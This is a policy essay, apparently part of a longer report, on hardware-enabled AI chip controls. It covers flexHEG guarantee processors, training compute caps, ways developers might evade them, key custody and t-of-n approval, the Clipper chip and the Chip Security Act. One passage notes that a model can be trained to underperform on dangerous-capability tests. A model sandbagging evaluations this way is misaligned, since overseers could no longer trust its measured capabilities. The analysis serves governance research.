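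The most complete proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency came up with the idea, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed it into a first design in *Interim Report*. Dalrymple wanted the chips to enforce public rules with no software bugs or possibility of tampering, and without any authority needing to know who owned a chip or where it was. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) still support the project but concede that early versions probably could not achieve this.

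### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

A flexHEG adds a small second computer, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. All data and instructions going to or from the chip pass through this processor, which can encrypt them, sign statements about them or block them. It can also read some of the chip's internal state. Governments could give it new rules through a firmware update, which is why the designers call the guarantees flexible.

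In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann promises that the processor would monitor the chip with "full confidentiality". The processor has access to practically everything, including the model and its training data, so this promise holds only if nobody can extract that information from the processor.

The designers therefore put both chips in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases the secret keys and may also blow tiny fuses throughout the AI chip so that the chip never works again. No remote command could blow the fuses, because their circuit is separate from the guarantee processor. The doubts about protecting licensed chips from a state's engineers apply here too, and breaking into a single enclosure might be enough to steal a powerful model.

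The processors on thousands of chips also have to exchange messages that nobody can read or alter on the way. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for an early guarantee processor is the network card, because data bound for other servers already pass through it and because another manufacturer could supply a replacement card.

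### Building a processor that rivals would trust

No government would accept this processor if it suspected that a rival had hidden a back door in it. The designers would publish the circuit design and the code so that anyone could examine them, and owners could compile the firmware themselves. Publication may not be enough, since some people suspect that America's National Security Agency planted a subtle weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published US standard for generating random numbers.

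Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that experts from rival states design the components together and justify each choice to one another. If the rivals cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own processor, and the device would run only when both processors gave the same answer. Neither bloc could then get a forbidden run past the other's processor. But either could sabotage the device by making its own processor disagree.

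Someone would also have to check that the factories build what the designers published. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors thoroughly test about one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 altered devices got into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 3,900 altered devices, the number of H100s needed to perform 10²⁵ operations in thirty days, the chance would be 98%. With a single altered device, the chance would be only 0.1%, so sampling protects a limit on large training runs much better than it protects a model from theft.

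### Enforcing a cap on training computation

If several governments agreed to cap training at 10²⁶ operations per model, the guarantee processors would have to keep a joint count, because each chip can meter only its own work. Petrie and Aarne describe step by step how they would do this.

1. The developer restarts every chip, which clears its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
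2. While the AI chip works, its guarantee processor keeps count of the operations.
3. When the chip sends a partial result to another chip, the processor attaches a table listing every chip that may have contributed to the result and how many operations each performed.
4. The receiving processor merges this table with its own. If both tables list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. The processor adds up the table. If the next step would take the total over 10²⁶, it blocks that step.

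The table prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed 3,000 operations between them. A table for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

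A developer might try to cheat by training a model up to the limit, copying it out and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. The processors therefore record a hash of the data that enters. Before a run can use a large amount of data, either an auditor must vouch for it or its hash must have been on a public record for some time, such as three months. To reach 10²⁷ operations, the developer would need ten runs in a row with nine three-month waits between them, which would add more than two years. Honest developers who want to train on fresh data would also have to wait or show some of it to an auditor, so closing this loophole would reduce privacy somewhat.

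### What an inspector would learn

If the chips enforce the cap themselves, the count never has to leave them. Governments that want evidence could ask for a signed certificate. The full table would show a rival roughly how large the developer's cluster is and how heavily the developer used it. The guarantee processors can reduce the table to a total, such as 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and then to a signed yes or no on whether the model used fewer than 10²⁶. An inspector who receives only this answer learns whether a model with a particular hash met the limit, but not its exact size, design, data or purpose.

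The developer may also have to show that it has not trained a larger model on its other chips. The processors would then have to account for all the work done on every chip, and for the time each chip was idle. They could still report the result in one sentence, such as "no run on these chips exceeded the limit in March". But an inspector would also need to know whether "these chips" are all the chips the company has.

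This is one reason Dalrymple's original goal is out of reach for now. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could justifiably trust such a device before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit some of the devices. To arrange the visits, inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The certificate would reveal almost nothing about the work, but the authorities would still know who had the chips and where.

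### Other ways to disclose less

Location checks can also be made to reveal less. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip could delay its reply so that the measurement only just shows it is in a permitted region. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur always answered after 12 ms, just inside the 13 ms limit that rules out mainland China, the landmark's operator would learn only that the chip was within 1,800 km, though its network address might still reveal the city. Alternatively, the chip could time the landmark's signed replies itself and report only that it was in a permitted area.

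Trusted execution environments are the most mature of the stronger tools, because customers can already buy them. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are using them to build signed records of the software and data that went into a model. An auditor may have to read those records, which reveals a lot, but a program inside the sealed part of the chip can instead check them and release only the result. The same method allows a private test of a model. The developer supplies the encrypted model, the tester supplies the encrypted questions, and only the score comes out. Researchers had built a prototype by 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues.

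A trusted execution environment can prove what ran inside it, but the owner can still run something else outside it. In April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet work across several servers, and physical attacks on such environments became public the same year. Petrie and Aarne think the technology may be good enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own hardware, but rival states would need other evidence as well.

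A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of sealed hardware to show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a training run followed the rules while keeping the model and the data secret. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Blockchain companies have paid for steady improvements, but they have far less data to verify. If a proof took a thousand times as much computing as the work it covers, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. A proof also covers only the run that the developer chose to declare, so inspectors would still need to find out what the other chips were doing.

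Re-running a sample of the work, as in Shavit's scheme, takes much less computing. Baker and colleagues propose doing it in small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides guard. If the developer had falsified 1% of the pieces of work it declared, re-running 230 random pieces would give a 90% chance of catching at least one false one. If the run had 100,000 pieces and took 39,000 chips one month, about ninety chips could re-run the sample in a month.

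The model and data would have to enter the neutral facility, but the inspectors would need to see only whether the results matched. They would also need evidence that the developer had declared all its work. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate the data centre's total computing, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Detecting code and data designed to pass the re-run while hiding something else is still an open problem.

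### How close these tools are to use

In 2024, the flexHEG project was building a rough prototype from off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The designers did not intend the prototype to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne outlined a $10 million to $100 million programme to develop a working version. Their estimates for its four main parts add up to at least 50 person-years, including about 24 to record and check what thousands of chips are doing together.

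They thought deployment could take two to four years if the devices fitted easily into existing data centres. If chip designers had to build the processor into new chips, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work to replace older ones in frontier development. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely, since Ansari found in 2026 that even simpler on-chip meters lacked working prototypes.

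Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of the wider set of tools in July 2025. They found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to break them. Until that changes, they expect determined states to be able to get around both on-chip features and devices attached to chips. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could start much sooner. These may intrude more on the people who work in AI, even if they reveal less about the models.

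### Rules about quantity and rules about content

Even a perfect flexHEG might not be able to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work. This is thedavidsj's objection to tight chip controls, and the designers largely accept it where the danger depends on intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for weaknesses. The chip performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie add that a chip would have difficulty detecting that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

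A chip can enforce a limit on quantity or location without information about the user's intent. It can count operations, measure the amount of training data, check how many chips are working together and time a signal to a landmark. Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can predict what every program will do from its code alone. A guarantee processor can avoid this problem by recording operations as they happen.

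These rules can limit computation precisely, but computation is only a rough measure of danger. A developer could train several smaller models, each under the cap, and send each question to the model best suited to it. Such a system would probably be weaker than one large model, but stronger than the cap was meant to allow. People could also combine or retrain models outside the scheme. Petrie and colleagues guess that this would improve the models no more than a tenfold increase in training computation would. Governments worried about models trained with 10²⁶ operations might therefore set a limit of 10²⁵ for models that leave the protected chips.

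Enforcing a rule against designing pathogens or planning cyberattacks requires judging the content of the work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an AI model could do this locally by reading the records of the work and releasing only its conclusion. That might protect privacy, but mistakes would be hard to correct. Even the software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and judging a job's purpose is far harder. If the model wrongly blocked a company's drug research, the company might have to reveal the research to appeal. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the company could instead reproduce the mistake on a less sensitive example, but this may not always be possible.

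Openness also conflicts with security here. A cheat can keep disguising a forbidden job until it passes a public test, but rival governments have no reason to trust a secret one. A cap on computation has less of this problem, because knowing the limit does not reduce the number of operations a job needs.

Governments could test the finished model instead of judging the work that produced it. The chips could require regular tests during training and block further training if the model became too good at something dangerous. But a developer can train a model to do badly on a test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and checking for it would probably require inspecting the training closely.

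A more promising approach is for people to judge a model in advance and for the chips to check only which model is running. A developer could encrypt a powerful model so that it ran only on approved flexHEG chips, with its safeguards in place. Users could run the model privately, and the developer would know that nobody had removed the safeguards. This could work well for a few widely used models. It would not help with a new model trained from scratch below the cap, and a dangerous request could still get past the safeguards.

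The objection is therefore right about checking what a computation is for, but mostly wrong about checking its size and location. Rules that reveal very little could do much to address the fear of a huge training run that nobody can control, but not the fear of terrorists using a small model.

### Switching off a chip that reveals nothing

A chip can keep what it is being used for private and still let others shut it down. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, each processor would have to install a signed update regularly, for example every three months, or it would block its AI chip. The updates would keep the rules current and close security holes. Whoever signs them could also stop the chips by withholding a signature, without learning anything about what the chips were doing. The design would require several parties to sign each update, so that no single government could impose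 new rules.

Privacy can keep an authority from singling out a newspaper's chips for shutdown, because an authority that cannot tell chips apart can only shut down all of them. For example, if chips have to check their location to keep running, they could send anonymous messages to the landmark servers, whose operator would not know which messages to ignore. But the operator could refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself. And if inspections require a register of owners, the authority will know which chips belong to the newspaper anyway.

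Companies could also use these tools without seeing any private data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that chipmakers might use them to enforce their terms of service, for instance to stop customers from linking cheap gaming GPUs together to train AI. A chip could limit the size of its cluster without revealing what the customer was training.

One safeguard is a set of basic rights that nobody could revoke. If the governments stopped signing updates, a chip would fall back to rules that still allowed, for example, any work in a small cluster with slow connections to the outside. This could protect a university or a small newspaper, but perhaps not a national health service that needed thousands of linked chips. If the limit were too generous, forbidden projects could run within it. Any flaw in the fallback rules would be very hard to fix, because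 owners could refuse the repair.

Governments could also use flexHEGs only to verify claims, with no ability to block work. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would give states no new direct power over chips, since an owner could always refuse to provide evidence. They also think such an agreement would probably be more stable, because if one side broke it, the other could respond at once without first having to break the restrictions in its own chips. But verification alone would not stop a developer who did not care about the consequences.

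Binding commitments are a compromise between the two. An owner could lock its own chips to a rule for, say, a year, and use the chips to prove to a rival that nobody could undo the lock before then. The rival would do the same. Each side could renew its promise well before it expired, so a failure to renew would give the other some warning. Neither side could switch off the other's chips, but the arrangement would not restrain anyone who refused to join.

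Aarne and Petrie respond to worries about abuse by arguing that governments will impose some oversight anyway if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that flexHEGs would make that oversight more private and less one-sided. That is plausible for governments already determined to act. But a promise of privacy might also persuade the public to accept an off-switch it would otherwise have rejected.

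Unless the rules forbid it, the parties who sign the chips' updates could also remove the privacy protections later and make the chips report on their owners. Dalrymple wanted the first set of rules to ban any later rule that did this. Petrie and colleagues concluded in 2025 that such a ban was probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define "reporting" precisely enough for a computer to recognise every form of it, and then put that definition in firmware that nobody could ever change.

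## Who would hold the keys

The people who sign a chip's updates might also decide who gets a licence, so it matters a great deal who they are. Petrie does not address this in the off-switch design, except to name domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible key holders.

Any key holder could pressure others and could come under pressure itself. Hackers might steal its keys, a new owner or government might take it over, or it might cease to exist.

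### A company, a government or an auditor

The chip designer is the easiest choice because it already signs the firmware. If Nvidia held the keys, it could threaten any of its customers, from a start-up to a foreign health service, and the US government could threaten Nvidia. In 2026 the government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Anthropic could release the model again only after promising extra safeguards. Although that ban concerned a model, the government could make the same kind of demand of a company with the keys to millions of chips, and a foreign customer would be wise to assume that Washington could use any key Nvidia holds. Anyone who bought Nvidia would also get the keys, and if Nvidia went bankrupt, it might have no staff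 left to sign licence renewals.

If the government holds the keys, it can threaten everyone who depends on the chips, including other governments. Voters, courts and the legislature can restrain it at home, but a foreign state can do little except retaliate in trade. An authoritarian leader would gain control of the keys on taking office. If a foreign intelligence service stole them, the government might not tell chip owners. Governments seldom dissolve, but US agencies have closed for weeks at a time when Congress failed to agree on a budget, long enough for weekly licences to expire.

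For location checks, CSET recommends an operator independent of the chipmakers and certified by BIS. A similar body could issue licences, with no customers to favour or competitors to punish. But BIS could threaten to withdraw the body's certificate, so foreign chip owners would gain little protection from Washington. A small organisation would probably also be worse than Nvidia or an intelligence agency at keeping out a state's hackers, and more likely to run out of money. Someone else would need to hold backup keys and have a legal duty to take over if the body failed.

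### The owner

An owner that holds the keys to its own chips gains no power over anyone else's. Nobody could use the keys to shut down its chips from abroad, though its own government could still send the police. Stolen keys would affect only that owner's chips, and stolen chips would stop working once the thief ran out of licences. If the owner went bankrupt, its creditors would need the keys, or the chips would be worthless.

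Owner-held keys would best suit someone who fears lasting control by a state, but they would be close to useless against uncontrolled development, because a reckless developer that owned its chips would license itself. They would also protect users less than owners. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so a few cloud companies would be able to stop their customers' work, as they already can by closing an account. Sastry and colleagues see no sign that cloud companies use this power for political ends, though they allow that this could change. They would still not leave decisions about access to these companies, because a company that earns money from every customer has a reason to accept too many.

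### An alliance or an international body

Belfield describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Its members could also share control of the chips. One starting point might be the network of government AI safety institutes, which Belfield says includes Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Singapore, several European countries and the EU. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not on the list.

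An alliance could put pressure on every country outside it. The United States, its strongest member and home to Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, could also put pressure on the other members. If one member's government turned authoritarian, the others could outvote it, provided the keys were divided among the members. But the alliance might run a single signing centre in one country because that would be cheaper, and the host would be left with the keys if the alliance broke up.

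An international body could be coerced or captured, even though it sounds more neutral. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as check compliance with safety rules, so poorer countries would have a reason to join. If it also held the keys, it could threaten any state that had no chips of its own. But it would have no police or factories, and it would depend on a host country, its largest funders and chipmakers who agreed to build its public key into their products. The United States could therefore probably coerce the agency far more easily than the reverse. A group of members could also capture it gradually by filling its senior posts.

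Dissolving the agency would be especially difficult. If it closed without passing on its keys, every chip that needed its licences would stop within one licence period. Even governments that had come to see the agency as oppressive would be afraid to abolish it, so its control could last. Any treaty that set up the agency would need to say who could take over the keys, or how the chips could be released from licensing.

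### Rivals

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chips in registered data centres would eventually run software that let either country halt them at any time. Until that software was ready, the two countries would rely on cruder kill switches. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also put the two countries jointly in charge, but it relies more on inspectors.

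Neither government would have to trust the other, and each would lose heavily if it halted the chips without good reason and the other retaliated. This arrangement protects the two governments from each other much better than it protects anyone else. Two governments could stop a third country's chips, whereas under an American licence scheme only one could. Plan A tries to make up for this by promising middle powers a share of the world's computing power. In its scenario for 2035, about ten AI companies, spread over three to six countries, each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Astral Codex Ten, which supports the plan, concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

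A hacker who stole either country's keys could halt everything. If relations collapsed, each side might also be tempted to halt the other's chips before its own were halted, especially if its army had come to depend on them.

### The arithmetic of t-of-n approval

Plan A lets either rival act alone. Baker and colleagues instead recommend that, for any verification tool that can also enforce rules, several parties must approve each enforcement action. Cryptographers do this with t-of-n approval. The chip can store the public keys of n holders and accept a message only if at least t of the holders have signed it. Alternatively, the holders can split one private key into n shares, any t of which can produce a signature without anyone putting the whole key together. The chip then needs only one public key, and the holders can issue new shares if a member leaves, as long as they destroy the old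 ones.

Suppose three holders are asked to approve an abusive order, such as a firmware update that makes chips report on their owners. Each has an independent 10% chance of backing it. If the decision belonged to one holder alone, the order would pass 10% of the time. Under two-of-three approval, it passes if exactly two holders or all three back it, so the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If all three must approve, the probability is 0.1³ = 0.1%.

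Suppose each holder independently fails to sign a proper licence renewal 10% of the time, because of a cyberattack, a strike or a quarrel over money. Three-of-three renewal, which needs all of them to sign, would then succeed 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and fail 27.1% of the time.

| Approval rule | Abusive order passes | Proper renewal fails | Refusals needed to stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 10% | 10% | 1 |
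| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2 |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1 |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3 |

A licensed chip stops working when its licence is not renewed, so key holders can shut chips down by refusing to sign, without issuing an order. If renewal takes t signatures out of n, any n − t + 1 holders can block it. If it takes three out of three, any one holder can stop every chip. If each of the three independently refused 10% of the time, the chance of a shutdown would be 27.1%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about letting several parties vote on large training runs. Such a scheme would make it harder for anyone to act recklessly alone, but it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto.

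Chip licences have been compared to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when several authorised people cooperate. Failing to unlock a nuclear weapon usually does no harm, because it should stay locked nearly all the time. The comparison is less reassuring for licences, since someone has to unlock the chips every week or month and places like hospitals need them running nearly all the time.

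A 10% failure rate is much too high for a real system, but even a low rate matters over many renewals. If each of the three holders missed one weekly renewal in a thousand, the chance of at least one failed renewal in a year would be about 14% when all three had to approve, and about one in 6,400 when any two could approve.

Engineers could set separate thresholds for different decisions, such as two of three holders for renewals and all three for new rules. The chips would then keep running if one holder disappeared, and any holder could block a change that removed privacy protections. People would still disagree about how hard a shutdown should be. Those who fear uncontrolled development want a few refusals to be enough, because otherwise a government friendly to a reckless company could keep the company's chips running, while those who fear lasting control want a shutdown to need many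 refusals.

These figures also assume that the holders decide independently. If all three answer to the same president, and the president backs an abusive order 10% of the time, it passes 10% of the time under every rule in the table. Even partial dependence removes much of the protection. Suppose each holder still backs the order 10% of the time overall, but half of that comes from a shared cause that sways all three together. The order then passes 5.8% of the time under two-of-three approval and 5.0% under three-of-three, the latter being fifty times the earlier figure.

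Key holders could fail together even if they don't answer to the same boss. They might use the same signing software, so that one flaw would expose them all. They might also rely on the same intelligence report, in which case a forged account of a dangerous training run could persuade three honest holders at once. Giving each holder its own sources would help, but Sastry and colleagues point out that the details of a training run can be sensitive. Each additional holder who sees them could leak them.

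### Split keys in the Clipper chip

The United States tried split custody in the 1990s. In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials listen with legal authority. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes the system. Smid managed it, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

Each chip had its own secret key, which could unlock every call the chip encrypted. The government split this key into two parts, neither of which revealed anything about the whole key on its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, held one part and a division of the Treasury held the other. To listen to a call, investigators had to send both agencies the chip's identity number and a certificate of their legal authority. Officers from each agency would then bring their part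 on a disk and load it into a special decryption machine. The investigators had to erase the key when the authorised surveillance ended.

Requiring both agencies to approve gave real protection against a corrupt official in one of them. Audit records and a strict division of duties added to this. The people who programmed the chips could not act for either agency, and the agencies' officers could not use the decryption machines.

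The two holders were much less independent of the government as a whole, since both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the president. The Justice Department, which sponsored the system, also oversaw its first user, the FBI. The agencies checked that investigators had a certificate, not whether the surveillance was justified. Two such holders could stop a lone police officer without a warrant, but probably not a president whose own lawyers were willing to sign the certificates. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, quotes a 1996 warning that bad people sometimes win elections, and that with the wrong technology in place theirs might be "the last government we ever elect".

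The whole key also existed for a time in the secure facility where the chips were programmed, before it was split. Officers from both agencies had to be present, and each supplied some of the random data used to generate the keys. AI chips would have a similar weak point because the chipmaker controls the firmware.

Clipper's best-known technical failure was a weak check in the chip, not a problem with custody of the keys. Each chip sent a short data field with every call, which investigators needed to recover the key, and the receiving chip checked the field before decrypting. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls finding in 1994 that the check was only 16 bits long. A user could try about 65,000 random fields until one passed, then use strong encryption that the government could not unlock. Denning and Smid estimated that this would take about 42 minutes, too long for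 a phone call but perhaps practical for email. They expected later devices to lock up after too many bad fields.

The system also lacked customers. Before adopting the standard in February 1994, the government received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, according to the Federal Register (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of the comments. AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with the Clipper chip, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000, and the government had promised to buy a significant number of them. Clipper was defunct by 1996, according to the Crypto Museum.

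Clipper is good evidence that splitting keys between two agencies of one government will not satisfy people who distrust that government. It is much weaker evidence of how well split custody resists abuse, because so few people used the chips. Use of the standard was also voluntary, so anyone who distrusted it could buy something else, but buyers would have no such alternative if every advanced AI chip had the controls. And if one agency had lost its half of the keys, the telephones would have kept working, whereas an AI chip that needed both halves to renew its licence would have stopped.

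### Buterin's proposal to stop all chips or none

Agencies that each hold part of a key could still agree to single someone out. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a chip scheme that would make this impractical. He prefers to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and offers the scheme in case something stronger proves necessary. It would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare for more capable AI.

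Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so the same three would work on every chip, and the bodies could not renew one owner's chips without renewing everyone's. Owners could copy the signatures from one another, which would make it hard to withhold them from any one country.

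Buterin suggests that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. This would prevent the three bodies from announcing a halt while secretly sending valid signatures to a friendly army, because any signature that worked for the army would be public and would work for everyone.

This removes selective denial, the feature that makes licences so useful for coercion. A government that wanted to punish a small ally over a trade treaty could not shut off the chips in the ally's hospitals without shutting off those in its own. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI and that ordinary safety laws would exempt them. Exemptions are harder to build into hardware, and inspectors could check random devices for them. Buterin contrasts this equal treatment with export controls,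 which rest on trusting one's own side and not the other.

Since all three signatures are necessary, however, any one body could still halt every chip by withholding its own. A body whose members rely on AI would lose a lot by carrying out such a threat, but one controlled by countries with few chips would lose little. A country with a secret stock of unrestricted chips would lose even less, so the scheme depends heavily on factory inspections. If one signature in a thousand is missed, as assumed earlier, the world's industrial AI chips would have about a 14% chance of stopping by mistake in any year. The bodies could publish signatures three weeks early to allow time for repairs, but a deliberate halt would then take three weeks longer.

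Signatures that work on every chip are also harder to protect against reuse. A common signature cannot contain each chip's own random number, so it might contain a week number instead. But a chip without a reliable clock cannot check the date, so chips that had sat in a warehouse for a year might run for another year on old signatures from the public record. Buterin's trusted chip would probably need a protected clock or some other way to confirm a signature was recent.

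Because the scheme treats all developers equally, the bodies cannot stop a single reckless one. If a company's engineers said they could not control their model, the bodies would have to halt industrial AI worldwide or let the company continue. They would probably hesitate, and the company would know it. The scheme therefore suits a general emergency much better than ordinary enforcement.

Even a successful halt would leave some computing capacity. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, a 90% cut would leave two million, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days at 30% of peak speed. A 99% cut would leave 200,000, which would take about three weeks. But in either case, the chips would be scattered among many owners. Buterin accepts this remaining capacity because aiming for 100% would mean putting controls in laptops and forcing small countries to comply. The nuisance of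 going online every week should also discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. Buterin calls such measures "temporary stopgaps" because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

### Courts, expiry dates and public logs

Sastry and colleagues propose legal limits on any control over computing power, set by statute where possible. The law could restrict which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand and whom it may regulate. They would exempt small-scale computing and review the rules at least once a year, since a threshold that covers a few companies today might cover thousands later. They also suggest public consultation on new rules, protection for whistle-blowers, inspectors general inside the regulator, advisory boards, public reports and the right to challenge decisions in court.

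A court can only help if it acts before the harm is done. A newspaper whose weekly chip licence lapsed might win its case after three months, but by then it could have lost its readers. The law could require the regulator to keep renewing licences until a judge had ruled, but a reckless developer could then finish a large training run while its case was being heard. A workable compromise would let the regulator refuse a licence immediately in an emergency, with the refusal expiring after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

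Expiry dates can also apply to the whole system. A legislature could authorise licensing for two years at a time, so officials would have to make the case for each renewal. But the chips could still require signatures after the law expired. Unless the law made someone responsible for removing that requirement, owners would lose the use of their chips when the regulator's authority ended, instead of being freed from its control.

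Engineers could instead build chips whose licence requirement expires. A chip might run without licences after it had used 260 weekly ones, or about five years' worth. By then it would be well behind the newest chips, and a smuggler who could not get licences would never reach that number. This would limit the key holder's power over old chips but not new ones, so a country that wanted to escape that power would have to use older hardware. It would also weaken a halt meant to last for decades.

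Public logs expose secret approvals more easily than refusals. If chips accept only signatures that appear in a public record, as Buterin suggests, the key holders cannot secretly license a forbidden training run or install a special update on a dissident's machines. But a refusal leaves no trace unless the log also records requests, which could reveal who owns which chips. Owners could instead post their own requests only when they had a complaint, which would protect everyone else's privacy.

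Most of these safeguards assume a government with working courts, and rivals sharing control would have no equivalent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A's technical checks do not supply legal authority, procedures for settling disputes or legitimacy. If China halted an American data centre because it suspected a secret training run, no existing court could issue a ruling binding on both governments. The treaty would have to create such a court, or leave the two sides to negotiate while the data centre stood idle.

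Domestic courts and inspectors can restrain a key holder only while it obeys them. A leader who has cancelled an election can dismiss the inspectors and ignore the judges, but cannot sign for a foreign key holder. An independent foreign holder whose signature was required could still block a hostile update after every domestic safeguard had failed. But it could not keep an opposition newspaper's chip licence from lapsing unless the rules let other holders renew it without the leader.

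## Whether limited chip controls stay limited: the record so far

Opponents of chip controls, including Vipra, expect powers that start narrow to grow. The record covers only about eighteen months, but it already includes a bill that lawmakers rewrote several times, a monitoring tool that Nvidia first offered as optional, and new uses of American export law.

A control can grow by covering more chips, by doing more to each chip, or by serving purposes that officials did not mention at first. So far, these changes have not happened together.

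### From a start-up lock to a location check

The first plan in Congress was stronger than any version of the bill that followed. In early May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* described the plan of Bill Foster, later a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act. One set of rules would require exporters' chips to verify their location, and another would stop a chip from starting up without an export licence. Foster admitted that the start-up lock would be harder to build, but thought it was time to discuss it with chipmakers.

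The lock was gone within days, when Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in the middle of that month. As first introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on every exported advanced chip within 180 days. Instead of the lock, it would have required the Commerce Department to study, within a year, ways to check what chips were working on and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary of Commerce found any such mechanism appropriate, the department would have had to make it compulsory within two more years.

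The aims of this study went beyond smuggling to include any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considered appropriate. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, read the bill as opening the way to slowed chips or a kill switch (off-switch). The bill did not use those words, but the reading seems fair, since it is hard to think of another reason to modify a smuggled chip.

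By 15 July 2025 Huizenga had a milder draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). It extended the first deadline to one year, listed several acceptable mechanisms besides location pings, and added a clause on kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry.

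In June 2026 Huizenga offered the text again as an amendment to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill. The table compares this version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with the first one.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to detect diversion, including audits |
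| Checking what chips are working on | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Modifying smuggled chips | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Off-switches | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Who must supply data on chips | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting them |

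On most rows the bill became weaker, and the last changes came after the committee's unanimous vote. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which would have required exporters to tell BIS when nobody could confirm that a chip was still where it should be. The June version lets Commerce decide whether to include such a duty in its rules.

The last row goes the other way. Both versions allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, but the later one lets it demand information from many more people. Commerce could also set different requirements "by geographical region and by party". Officials would presumably use this power to concentrate on likely smuggling routes, but it would also let them burden one country with inspections and accept paperwork from another.

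### What the kill-switch clause forbids

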